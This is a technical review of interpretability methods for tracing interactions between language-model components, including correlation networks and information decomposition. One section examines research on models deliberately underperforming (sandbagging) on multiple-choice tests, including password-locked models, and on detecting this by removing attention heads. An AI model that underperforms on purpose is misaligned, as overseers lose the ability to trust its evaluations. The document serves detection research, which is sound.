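The test of whether a piece is necessary is stricter than ordinary ablation. The model has to preserve its output when the unnecessary pieces are removed in *any* combination, including partial removals that the procedure chooses to do as much damage as possible. If two pieces cancel, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. A test that only removed them together would classify both as unnecessary, whereas this one keeps both. A search for interactions can miss such a pair when it tests one component at a time.

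The researchers ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. In the attention layer they studied most closely, the pieces typically spanned several heads. One query piece and one key piece together made heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention in every head where it was strong. A researcher who scored heads separately would have seen several partly similar heads instead of one mechanism.

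### A piece that needs a partner

One query piece in the same layer can be active without having an effect. It responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually necessary only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", and seldom after "she" or "they".

Bushnaq and colleagues found the explanation in the attention scores. They split the scores into pairs of query and key pieces, as Kamath and colleagues split them into pairs of features. The query piece couples strongly with two key pieces. One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words appears earlier in the text, the query piece has little to match and hardly affects attention. Its activation is high whether or not these words appear, so measuring that activation wouldn't show when the piece affects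 attention.

The mechanism is crude, since a verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence is also less direct than for the previous example, because it rests on estimates of each piece's importance and on reading examples.

It is unclear how far the decomposition can be trusted in general. Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about the loss it had after a tenth of its training. When the researchers optimised the removals to cause damage, the output changed moderately after 20 steps (a divergence of 0.83), but the divergence reached 25.3 after 160 steps. Some combinations of the pieces that the method calls unnecessary therefore do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable. The model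 is also tiny by current standards, and the method requires a separate optimisation for each new model.

### Wiring that training changes

Parameter decomposition describes the weights of one model. When researchers compare a model before and after further training, the two versions can have different connections even on inputs where all their activations match, as the earlier example with $b = wa + c$ showed.

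Edge scores are well suited to comparing a model before and after training. Suppose a component affects the output only through receiver A before training and only through receiver B afterwards, with the same strength. The component's own score is 1 both times, but the score of its edge to A falls from 1 to 0 and the score of its edge to B rises from 0 to 1. A researcher who compared only component scores would miss this change in its role.

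An edge can stay in a circuit after training only if the components at both ends do. If each component has a 90 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, at most 81 percent of the edges will survive on average. Edges therefore tend to change more than components even when training doesn't rewire the surviving components, so showing that training mainly rewires existing components requires more edge change than the loss of components would cause.

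Ranking components by how much their weights changed, $\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert$, takes less compute and needs no prompts. However, the effect of a weight change on a given input is the change multiplied by that input. If one component's weights change by 5 in a direction in which its input is always 0, its output stays the same. If another component's weights change by 0.1 in a direction in which its input is 50, its output changes by 5. The ranking places the first component above the second, even though only the second component's output changed.

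An informal experiment posted to an online forum suggests this can happen in practice. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give bad medical advice, it restored parts of the original model's activations to see which ones made the advice safe again. The parts whose weights had changed most weren't the ones that mattered most (the rank correlation was −0.167). The best set consisted of 17 attention heads. The experiment covered one main model and one training run, and the search began by discarding the parts whose weights had changed least, which could distort the correlation.

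Restoring a head's activation also reverses whatever earlier layers have done to its input, so a head can score well even if its own weights haven't changed. An intervention may therefore work best somewhere other than where training changed the model. A large weight change is a reason to test a component, but only an intervention can show whether the component is responsible.

Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, go straight to the intervention. ("Relational" here refers to databases whose tables link to one another.) They trained four copies of a small transformer from the same initial weights, each on artificial databases from a different generator. All four had the same built-in routes for passing information between tables. To find out which copies used them, the researchers shuffled the links in a real database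 and measured the increase in prediction error:

| Training data | Increase in error after shuffling the links |
|---|---|
| RelDiff | 83.6% |
| PluRel | 6.1% |
| GRDM | 5.3% |
| RDB-PFN | 3.4% |
| None (random weights) | 4.9% |

One of the internal routes gathers information from the rows that point to a given row. Switching it off raised the RelDiff copy's error by about half but barely changed the error of the other trained copies. So the same connection can matter much more in one model than in another with an identical design. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the RelDiff copy learned to use the links because doing so helped on its training data. They call this explanation a hypothesis, since the four datasets also differed in other ways.

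### Costs and coverage

The methods differ in what they require and in which of the earlier senses of "relational" they measure.

| Method | Main cost | Needs paired prompts? | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | One patched run per edge | Yes | Influence of one component on another |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Yes | The same, approximately |
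| The same with integrated gradients | Several more passes (five steps in the benchmark) | Yes | Influence averaged over states between the prompts |
| Query-key attribution | Sparse autoencoders for every layer | No | Matching between features |
| Contrastive covariance | Thousands of prompts | Needs examples that match and examples that don't | Matching on a property named in advance |
| Attention-causal communication | One forward pass per prompt | No | Matching, and the components behind it |
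| Parameter decomposition | An optimisation over the whole model | No | Matching between pieces of weights, and dependence on combinations |
| Weight-difference ranking | Two sets of weights and no runs | No | Candidates for wiring that training changed |

Methods that work on a single prompt are the obvious place to start when a component's output doesn't change between conditions. A researcher can use them to get a short list of senders, then design a corrupted prompt that changes each sender's output and confirm the connection by path patching. In the banana question, the corrupted prompt would replace "banana" instead of the colour.

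These methods trace connections on particular prompts or read them from the weights, except for contrastive covariance, which uses many examples to study one head at a time. Edges based on correlation require measuring which components vary together across a large set of inputs, and none of these methods does that.

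## Networks built from correlated activity

Neuroscientists have built networks from correlated activity for decades. Each brain region is a node, and two regions share an edge if their activity varies together, a relationship called functional connectivity. Some interpretability researchers now do the same with language models, using attention heads or neurons as the nodes. They record activations on many inputs, measure the dependence between every pair of components, and usually keep only the strongest as edges. If two heads vary together in one condition but not in another, the networks for the two conditions differ, even if each head's average activation stays the same.

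### Testing for a change in coupling

Brain-imaging researchers often test for such a change with a regression called *psychophysiological interaction*. They choose a seed region and predict another region's activity $y_t$ at time $t$ from the seed's activity $s_t$, the experimental condition $p_t$ and the product of the two:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_t + \beta_2 p_t + \beta_3\, s_t p_t + e_t.$$

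Here $p_t$ is +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and $e_t$ is the part the regression doesn't explain. When the seed's activity rises by one unit, the predicted activity of the other region rises by $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ in the first condition and by $\beta_1 - \beta_3$ in the second. A nonzero $\beta_3$ therefore means the coupling differs between the conditions.

For example, suppose the seed's activity averages 0 in both conditions, and the other region's activity is 0.8 times the seed's in the first condition and −0.2 times the seed's in the second. Both regions then average 0 in both conditions, so comparing averages shows no difference between the conditions. The regression gives $\beta_1 = 0.3$ and $\beta_3 = 0.5$.

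*Automatic processing of unattended object features by functional connectivity* used this regression to compare two kinds of block in a brain-scan experiment. It estimated $\beta_3$ for each participant and tested whether the estimates differed from zero across the group. The condition needs its own term, $\beta_2 p_t$, because two regions that only respond to the same task could otherwise look coupled. *Comparison of Hemodynamic Brain Responses* includes a separate term for every condition to make this mistake less likely.

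The choice of seed can bring back the weakness of comparing averages. That study took its seeds from regions whose average activity differed between two groups of people, so a region with equal average activity in both groups could never be a seed, though it could still be found coupled to one. *Reliability of Fronto–Amygdala Coupling during Emotional Face Processing* chose its seeds by anatomy, which avoids the problem.

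A nonzero $\beta_3$ may also arise because the condition changes how strongly the seed affects the other region, or because the seed changes how strongly the other region responds to the condition. The product $s_t p_t$ is the same in both cases, and *A Window into the Brain*, a review of psychiatric brain imaging, describes the result both ways. The regression also can't show which region influences the other or whether the connection is direct.

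A second method estimates a region's response on every trial and then correlates two regions' responses across the trials of each condition. *Responses in early visual areas to contour integration are context dependent* used both methods. They can disagree because a correlation also depends on unrelated noise. Suppose the seed's activity has a standard deviation of 1, and the other region's activity equals the seed's plus unrelated noise. The correlation is 0.71 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.45 if it has a standard deviation of 2. The seed's influence is the same in both cases, so the regression would show no change in coupling, while a comparison of correlations would show a large one. This matters for language models because the following studies build their networks from correlations.

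### Building a network of attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues compared honest answering with deliberate underperformance in four models: Mistral-24B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B. Only the prompt differs between the conditions, so the weights are the same in both. Their method resembles the trial-by-trial one, with questions in place of trials:

1. Run the model on the same 400 multiple-choice questions in each condition. At the last token before the answer, record the vector that each head produces before the output matrix $W_O$.
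2. For each head in each condition, subtract the head's average vector, then keep the $K$ directions in which the rest varies most.
3. For each pair of heads, compute $K$ canonical correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$.
4. Combine these correlations into one weight for the pair.
5. Keep the 25 percent of pairs with the highest weights as edges, and treat all edges as equal.

*Canonical correlation analysis* is needed because each head outputs a vector, not a single number. It finds the weighted sum of one head's values and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next strongest pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The weight of the pair is

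$$S_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \ln\!\big(1 - \rho_r^2\big).$$

Strong correlations count for much more than weak ones. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83 nats (a unit of information), while one of 0.5 contributes 0.14. If the activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, $S_{ij}$ estimates their mutual information, which is how much information one head's output gives about the other's. Otherwise, it only measures dependence.

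Even unrelated heads get a positive weight, because the analysis picks the directions that correlate best in a finite sample. With ten directions per head and 400 questions, the squared correlations of two unrelated heads would add up to about 0.25 on average, which gives a weight of about 0.13. Keeping a fixed share of the pairs makes this less of a problem, since a similar error in every weight would hardly change their order.

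Niyigaba and colleagues then sorted the heads into *communities*, groups of heads with more connections to each other than to the rest of the network. Dropping weak edges left up to 9.4 percent of a model's heads with no edges, so they identified the communities using a separate network that links each head to its most similar heads. They did this once, on honest answers to a different set of 400 questions, and used the same communities for both conditions.

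A head's score in each condition is the number of its edges to other heads in its community, divided by the number of other heads in the model. The researchers selected the heads whose scores fell most during underperformance, choosing from each community in proportion to its size.

### What the network can detect

Subtracting the average in step 2 removes any constant shift in a head's output. If underperforming added the same vector to a head's output on every question, a difference of means would detect the change, but the head's edges would stay the same. Doubling the head's output on every question wouldn't affect its edges either, because correlations don't depend on scale. The edges therefore contain only information that a difference of means doesn't capture.

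A difference of means might still find the selected heads, because whatever changes a head's correlations may well change its average too. Subtracting the average only keeps the change in average out of the network.

A head can also lose edges without changing itself. Its partners' outputs may have changed, or other pairs may have become more strongly correlated and displaced its pairs from the top 25 percent. The selection may therefore include heads that behave the same way in both conditions.

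### How the networks differed

Connections within communities became less common during underperformance in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities. The fall ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. The table gives the average score, as a percentage, for one of the four methods (Louvain):

| Model | Honest | Underperforming | Honest, with a paraphrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
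| Mistral-24B | 7.02 | 5.94 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15 | 4.74 | 5.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.79 | 5.10 | 5.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.44 | 5.93 | 6.53 |

These changes are larger than they look, because only 25 percent of all pairs are edges. In Mistral, the share of edges within communities fell from 28 to 24 percent. Both conditions have the same number of edges, so every edge lost within a community is replaced by one between communities. The strongest dependences therefore moved, but the heads did not necessarily become less coordinated overall.

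Changing the wording of the honest prompt had a much smaller effect, at most 0.24 points in any of the 16 combinations. Niyigaba and colleagues also tried five other kinds of prompt on Mistral and Qwen, and the scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.21 points. The most useful controls are the prompt that asked for random answers and the one that asked for refusals, because both would also lower accuracy if the models complied. The small changes in score therefore suggest that wrong answers alone don't produce the effect. The fall also appeared in all four models with two other measures of similarity.

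### Removing the selected heads

To test whether the selected heads affect the answers, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero at the last prompt token while the models were underperforming. ARC-Challenge, in the table, is a set of school science questions.

| Model and test | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.25% | 22.40% | 53.00% |
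| Mistral-24B, ARC-Challenge | 16.50% | 14.05% | 60.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.25% | 27.05% | 64.75% |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 17.75% | 16.90% | 81.50% |

Removing the selected heads at least doubled accuracy, while removing random heads slightly lowered it. When the models were answering honestly, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points in any combination of model and community method. In a separate experiment on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, removing the selected heads raised Mistral's accuracy by between 12.15 and 18.02 points, depending on the similarity measure.

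Niyigaba and colleagues correctly zeroed the heads before the output matrix. This matrix mixes the contributions of all the heads in a layer, so zeroing a slice of the layer's output after it doesn't remove any particular head. Huang (2026) describes this mistake in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. In Huang's test, the scores from the faulty method had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

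Huang also warns that accuracy can miss changes in confidence too small to change the answer. The small loss in honest accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the selected heads do little when the model answers honestly.

The researchers used several kinds of random heads as controls. Some matched the selected heads in layer, some in number of edges, and, in Mistral and Qwen only, some in both layer and output size. The selected heads did better than the average of each control. Their outputs were also 9 to 22 percent larger on average than those of random heads in the same layers.

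### Would standard methods have found the same heads?

Random heads are a fairly weak control. The selection clearly contains useful information, but heads chosen by a difference of means might have worked just as well.

An appendix to the study compares the two approaches in nine models that developers had trained to underperform. One approach ranks heads by their lost connections, the other by the normalised change in their activation, and both remove the same number of heads. Ranking by lost connections gave higher accuracy in all nine models. The difference was 50.00, 32.43 and 7.14 points in three models, but only 1.08 to 3.65 points in the other six.

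The smallest differences may be noise. The accuracies for the four Mistral models in this test are all multiples of 1/370, which suggests that the test had 370 questions. If so, the three smallest differences are only four, five and six questions. A difference of four or five questions can't be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (two-sided), even if the two selections gave the same result on every other question.

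If the models were independent, nine wins out of nine would still be unlikely by chance, since all nine would point the same way only about 1 time in 256. But the models aren't fully independent, because four are versions of Mistral.

In the Mistral models, the comparison may also favour the network. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's password can't observe the model answering honestly, so Niyigaba and colleagues approximated the honest condition by starting the model's answer for it. The added words probably shift many heads' average activations for reasons unrelated to underperformance. Subtracting the average removes these shifts if they are constant, but ranking heads by change in activation would presumably include them.

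This is decent evidence that ranking heads by their change in activation gives a worse set to remove, at least in some models. The comparison didn't include the four models in the main experiment, so the evidence doesn't extend to them. It didn't include activation patching either, so this isn't evidence that patching would miss these heads.

Patching may find these heads, since removing them changes the answers, and both patching and ablation measure effects on the answer. Both methods might still miss heads that matter only as a group, because the researchers removed the selected heads together and didn't test each one.

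In the main experiment, the average residual streams of Mistral and Qwen differed between honest and underperforming runs. As Niyigaba and colleagues removed more of the selected heads, the underperforming runs moved further along this difference in the honest direction. Comparing averages would therefore have detected the difference, but it wouldn't have shown which heads to remove.

### Different heads, similar results

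Each of the three similarity measures produced a different set of heads in Mistral, and removing any one of these sets raised accuracy substantially. It is therefore hard to attribute the underperformance to one particular set. Many heads may contribute to it, and removing any reasonable sample of them may be enough to raise accuracy.

Another experiment points the same way. Instead of removing heads, the researchers trained a small adjustment to each head's output $z$, using a few correct answers:

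$$z' = g z + u\,(v^\top z).$$

The number $g$ and the vector $u$ start at zero, so training starts from complete removal. Training raised accuracy on MMLU to 55.11 percent in Mistral and 49.65 percent in Qwen with randomly chosen heads, and to 71.35 and 70.25 percent with the selected heads. Intervening on the selected heads works better, but random heads can also recover much of the lost accuracy after a little training. The researchers say they haven't established a causal relationship between the network and underperformance.

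### Independent components

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of units that are active together, without comparing two conditions. They used *independent component analysis*, which brain-imaging researchers use to separate a recording into several overlapping sources. It writes the recorded activity $X$ as a mixture of hidden signals $S$:

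$$X = AS.$$

The method makes the signals as statistically independent as possible. Each entry of $A$ describes how strongly one unit follows one signal, and units with large entries for the same signal form a network. The study calls these units neurons, but they are the dimensions of each MLP layer's output. GPT-2 small has 9,216 of them.

In GPT-2, masking ten networks, which contain less than 2 percent of the units, lowered accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 91.63 to 54.36 percent. Masking a random 15 percent of the units lowered it only to 90.83 percent. A network's size didn't determine its importance. On a news-classification task, masking one network of 36 units lowered accuracy from 86.14 to 57.49 percent, while masking another of 72 units lowered it only to 84.71 percent.

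Masking ten networks reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on the film reviews from 84.40 percent to zero. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. This suggests that the model needs the masked units to work at all, but it does not identify the function of any particular network.

Random units are also a weak control for this method. If the hidden signals are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of unit $i$ is $\sum_k A_{ik}^2$, so a unit can have a large entry in $A$ only if its activity varies a lot. Removing highly variable units might do more damage than removing random ones, even if the variable units didn't work together. A better control would remove other units with similar variance.

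Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, dealt with part of this problem by rescaling each neuron's activity to the same variance before looking for networks. They then pruned the models, keeping the neurons that belong to networks, and compared their method with other pruning methods, including FLAP, which scores parts of the model by how much they fluctuate.

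At a pruning rate of 20 percent, with neither method using a correction term, Vicuna-7B averaged 54.2 percent over six benchmarks when pruned by correlated activity and 52.8 percent when pruned by FLAP. Llama-2 7B averaged 52.9 percent with either method. Using information about which neurons vary together therefore gave at most a small advantage over scoring each part by itself.

These networks can also help identify a model's origin, which is useful for detecting copied models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compared 64 networks in Llama-2 7B with 64 in its chat version on the same texts. The activity of the best-matching pair had an average correlation of 0.95. Some networks therefore survive further training, but this doesn't show what they do.

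### Communities of modules

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) connected parts of Llama models, called modules, by the skills they support rather than by correlated activity. They used pruning to estimate which modules matter for which datasets, and linked each dataset to the skills it requires. Two modules have a strong connection if they support similar skills.

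The resulting communities differed in their mix of skills by more than chance would explain. To test whether this difference was useful, the researchers trained either the community that matched a dataset's skills, an equal number of random modules, or all the modules. Training the matching community changed the weights most but did not clearly improve accuracy over training random modules. Training all the modules worked best. Statistically significant differences between communities can therefore be a poor guide to where to intervene.

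Large communities are also hard to test fairly, because removing any large group of heads does damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed a community of 184 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large. The model lost 108.5 percent of its gain from repeated text, compared with 20.3 and 23.9 percent when two kinds of matched random heads were removed. Removing the community also made the model's predictions on ordinary text much worse.

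In GPT-Neo, random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1 percent of the gain, so a community could hardly have destroyed more. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained more than half the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few heads left for a separate control group of the same size.

### Correlations compared with activations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, tested whether correlations contain information that activations lack. They took one layer at a time and correlated the activity of every pair of neurons (here, dimensions of the layer's hidden state) across the tokens of a text. They then trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from a larger model's internal activity, to predict perplexity, which measures how badly the language model predicts the text.

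In three small models, a probe that used the correlations explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in perplexity on new texts, compared with 39 to 43 percent for a probe that used activations. The gap was smaller for other properties. The better GPT-2 probes explained 54 percent of the variation in an artwork's release year from correlations and 34 percent from activations. For the location of a place, the figures were 65 and 57 percent.

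Much of the difference could come from the number of inputs. With 768 neurons there are 294,528 distinct pairs, so the correlation probe receives several hundred times as many inputs as a probe that receives one activation per neuron. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1 percent of correlations, these still explained more than 60 percent of the variation. But that leaves nearly 3,000 pairs, about four times the number of neurons.

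The correlations may also reveal the length of the text. Unrelated neurons have chance correlations of about $1/\sqrt{t}$ in a text of $t$ tokens, if their activity at different tokens is independent. That is about 0.06 for the shortest texts in the study (256 tokens) and 0.03 for the longest (1,024 tokens). Language models tend to predict later tokens better because they have more context, so length could help the probe predict perplexity. Comparing texts of equal length would show how much length helps the probe.

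Zheng and colleagues also ran an intervention, and it included a more demanding control than random removal. In the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, they disabled 1 percent of the neurons:

| How they chose the neurons | Fall in accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| At random | Less than 1% |
| Highest activation | At least 20% |
| Most connections (hubs) | 45.4% to 69.8% |

In all five models, removing hubs did more damage than removing the most active neurons. A neuron's number of connections therefore contains information about its importance that its activation level doesn't. However, a highly active neuron's activation may not change much between two conditions, and the experiment includes no ranking of neurons by patching.

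The hubs also seem to serve the model in general. In two of the models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs in every text the researchers checked. Finding them therefore doesn't locate a particular function, and comparing the networks for two conditions wouldn't pick them out, because they would be hubs in both.

### Correlation from shared input

Collecting more data doesn't remove the correlations that come from a shared source. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* simulated 50 neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but received shared input from the rest. The errors from shared input persisted even with 500 million time steps of data.

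*On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* and *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* describe similar errors with other methods. More elaborate models don't necessarily avoid these errors. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that common ways of estimating how neurons influence one another typically have systematic errors, and that choosing carefully which influences to include in the model reduces them.

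Two attention heads could be correlated simply because both respond to how difficult a question is. Suppose this shared signal has a variance of 4, and each head also has its own independent variation with a variance of 1. The heads' correlation is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If a new prompt reduces the variance of the shared signal to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, and the edge between the heads may disappear even though neither head ever influenced the other.

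Some edges in Niyigaba and colleagues' networks connect heads in the same layer. These heads work in parallel, so neither can affect the other at the token where the researchers recorded them. Any dependence an edge shows between them must come from the input they share.

Researchers can correct for a shared source if they have recorded it. *Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis* shows this in simulations, but warns that no measure is immune to a source that nobody recorded. For a source $k$ with a single activation, the corrected correlation between $i$ and $j$ is

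$$r_{ij \cdot k} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{ik}\, r_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ik}^2)(1 - r_{jk}^2)}}.$$

If both components have a correlation of 0.9 with the source and 0.81 with each other, the corrected correlation is 0.

Researchers can do this for any component of a language model, but correcting for all the other components at once requires a lot of data. The heads of GPT-2 small together output 9,216 numbers at each token, far more than researchers could separate with 400 questions without further assumptions.

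### Testing the edges

Shared input is less of a problem if researchers use the network only to choose components for an experiment. Niyigaba and colleagues removed the heads they had selected, which showed directly that those heads affect the answers. That result holds whether the heads' correlations came from direct influence or from a shared source.

However, that experiment tests the heads, not the connections between them. Zheng and colleagues also removed nodes. A head that loses connections might matter because of what it writes to the residual stream, and the lost connections might be a side effect.

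A researcher could test an edge by overwriting the earlier head's output and measuring the change in the later head. If the later head doesn't change, the correlation must have come from something else, such as a shared source. If it does change, repeating the test in both conditions would show whether the influence differs between them. Path patching could then show whether that connection affects the answer.

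Using the network to keep only a quarter of the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would cut the number of edges to test from 10,296 to 2,574. A researcher could start with the edges that the selected heads lost and skip any between heads in the same layer.

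## Information that only a combination of components carries

A correlation between two heads shows that their activity overlaps. But two components can also carry information only in combination, like $a$ and $b$ in the two-unit example. *Partial information decomposition* separates this information from what single components carry.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The decomposition starts from mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

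$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so a variable that reveals the result carries 1 bit about it and an unrelated variable carries 0.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together:

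$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2,$$

$$I(X_1, X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Now pool the two conditions of the two-unit example. All four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, and the output is +1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing $a$ leaves both outputs equally likely, and so does knowing $b$, so each unit carries 0 bits. Together they carry 1 bit. If none of the four parts can be negative, $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must all be 0, and the whole bit is synergistic. (Within a single condition the output never varies, so there is no information to divide.)

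Correlations miss this because $a$, $b$ and the output are pairwise uncorrelated in the pooled data. Correlating $a$ with $b$ separately in each condition would reveal the change, but the researcher would already have to know which inputs to separate. A probe that reads only $a$ is right half the time, and a linear probe that reads both units can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

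Synergy is a statistical property, and it isn't the same as a causal interaction. Suppose the output is $a + b$ instead of $ab$. It is then −2, 0 or 2, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, and each unit alone carries 0.5 bits about it. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

$$S - R = I(X_1, X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = 1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The synergy must be at least half a bit, even though the effects of $a$ and $b$ add, so their interaction is zero. Synergy between two components is therefore weak evidence that either one is a gate.

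The equations also leave a gap, since there are three of them and four unknowns. Researchers have to define one of the parts separately, and they usually choose redundancy. Williams and Beer took each possible value of the target, found the smaller of the two sources' information about that value, and averaged the results. They called this measure $I_{\min}$. A simpler rule, *minimum mutual information* (MMI), compares only the totals:

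$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\ I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

### Two components over time

*Integrated information decomposition* extends the scheme from one target to two. It treats a pair of components at one time step as the sources and the same pair at the next step as the targets, and divides up the information that the pair carries about its own future:

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}).$$

At each of the two steps, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) combines these categories across the two steps to get 4 × 4 = 16 terms. The main study of language models uses two of them, information that is redundant at both steps (Red→Red) and information that is synergistic at both steps (Syn→Syn).

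Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1 at random at every step, except that their product always stays the same. Neither unit alone helps predict the next step, but the two together predict the next product, so there is 1 bit of Syn→Syn. If the units are instead always equal and never change, there is 1 bit of Red→Red.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied this method to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families:

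1. Give the model 60 short prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a consoling dialogue, and have it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every generated token, record the length of each head's output vector. In DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, do the same for each expert, or block of weights.
3. Calculate Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of heads, and average them over the prompts.
4. Average each head's values over all its partners, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

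In every family, heads in the middle layers had the highest scores, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. The researchers call the middle region a *synergistic core*, after a similar finding in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, it developed only as the model trained, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

A head with only moderate synergy can score high if its redundancy is low. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 50th from the bottom for synergy and 5th from the bottom for redundancy scores 45. A head that ranks 90th for synergy and 80th for redundancy scores only 10, although it has more synergy.

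The researchers then tested whether the high-scoring heads matter. Removing heads in order of score changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of the top 25 percent of heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

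In their last experiment, they trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4) or the most redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, so the gains were large compared with the variation between runs, which may itself have been small. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three choices.

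Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which could happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Each group had only five runs, so a standard $t$-test would detect only differences of about $g = 1.3$ or more. The advantage over random heads barely exceeds that, and the test would have missed a smaller but real advantage under supervised training. The two experiments also used different training data.

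### What the length of a vector leaves out

The record leaves out each vector's direction. Suppose a head writes (3, 0) when the answer is "Mary" and (0, 3) when it is "John". Both vectors have length 3, so the record doesn't distinguish the two names. The researchers acknowledge that using the length is a simplification.

This is a serious limitation for studying hidden relations. In the two-unit example, the magnitudes of $a$ and $b$ never vary, so the pair would get a synergy of 0.

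The target also differs from the two-unit example, where it was the output. Here it is the lengths of the same two heads' vectors at the next token. So a pair can score high without carrying any information about the model's answer, and only the interventions connect the scores to performance.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) later used almost the same procedure on school mathematics problems and found synergistic heads concentrated away from the outer layers in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Another limitation is that they treated the lengths as Gaussian variables, so their estimate of information depends only on correlations. It would be 0 for the two-unit example, even with the signs included, because all the correlations in that example are 0.

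The effects that a Gaussian estimate can count as synergy are often ordinary ones, such as noise reduction. Suppose two heads both follow the same signal, which has a variance of 1, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Each head alone carries 0.5 bits about the signal, and the two together carry 0.79, because averaging them reduces the noise. Under MMI, 0.5 bits count as redundant and the remaining 0.29 as synergistic, even though the heads aren't combining different pieces of information.

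### Synergy or depth?

Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers, so comparing the two groups also compares different depths. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared synergistic heads with redundant and random ones, but didn't match the groups by layer.

Comparing against random heads doesn't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position, because the random heads come from the whole network. If the quarter of heads ranked most synergistic all sat in the middle third of the layers, adding noise to them would disturb three-quarters of the heads there, while adding noise to a random quarter would disturb about one in four heads throughout the network. Damage concentrated in the middle layers could reduce mathematics performance more, whether or not those heads were synergistic.

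Zhang and colleagues also found that removing synergistic heads did the most damage, removing random heads did less, and removing redundant heads did the least. They left out the first and last layers, which removes the most extreme differences in depth, but they didn't match the heads by layer either. When they skipped whole layers, without using the synergy scores, skipping middle layers tended to disturb later computation the most, so depth is a plausible explanation for the differences in damage.

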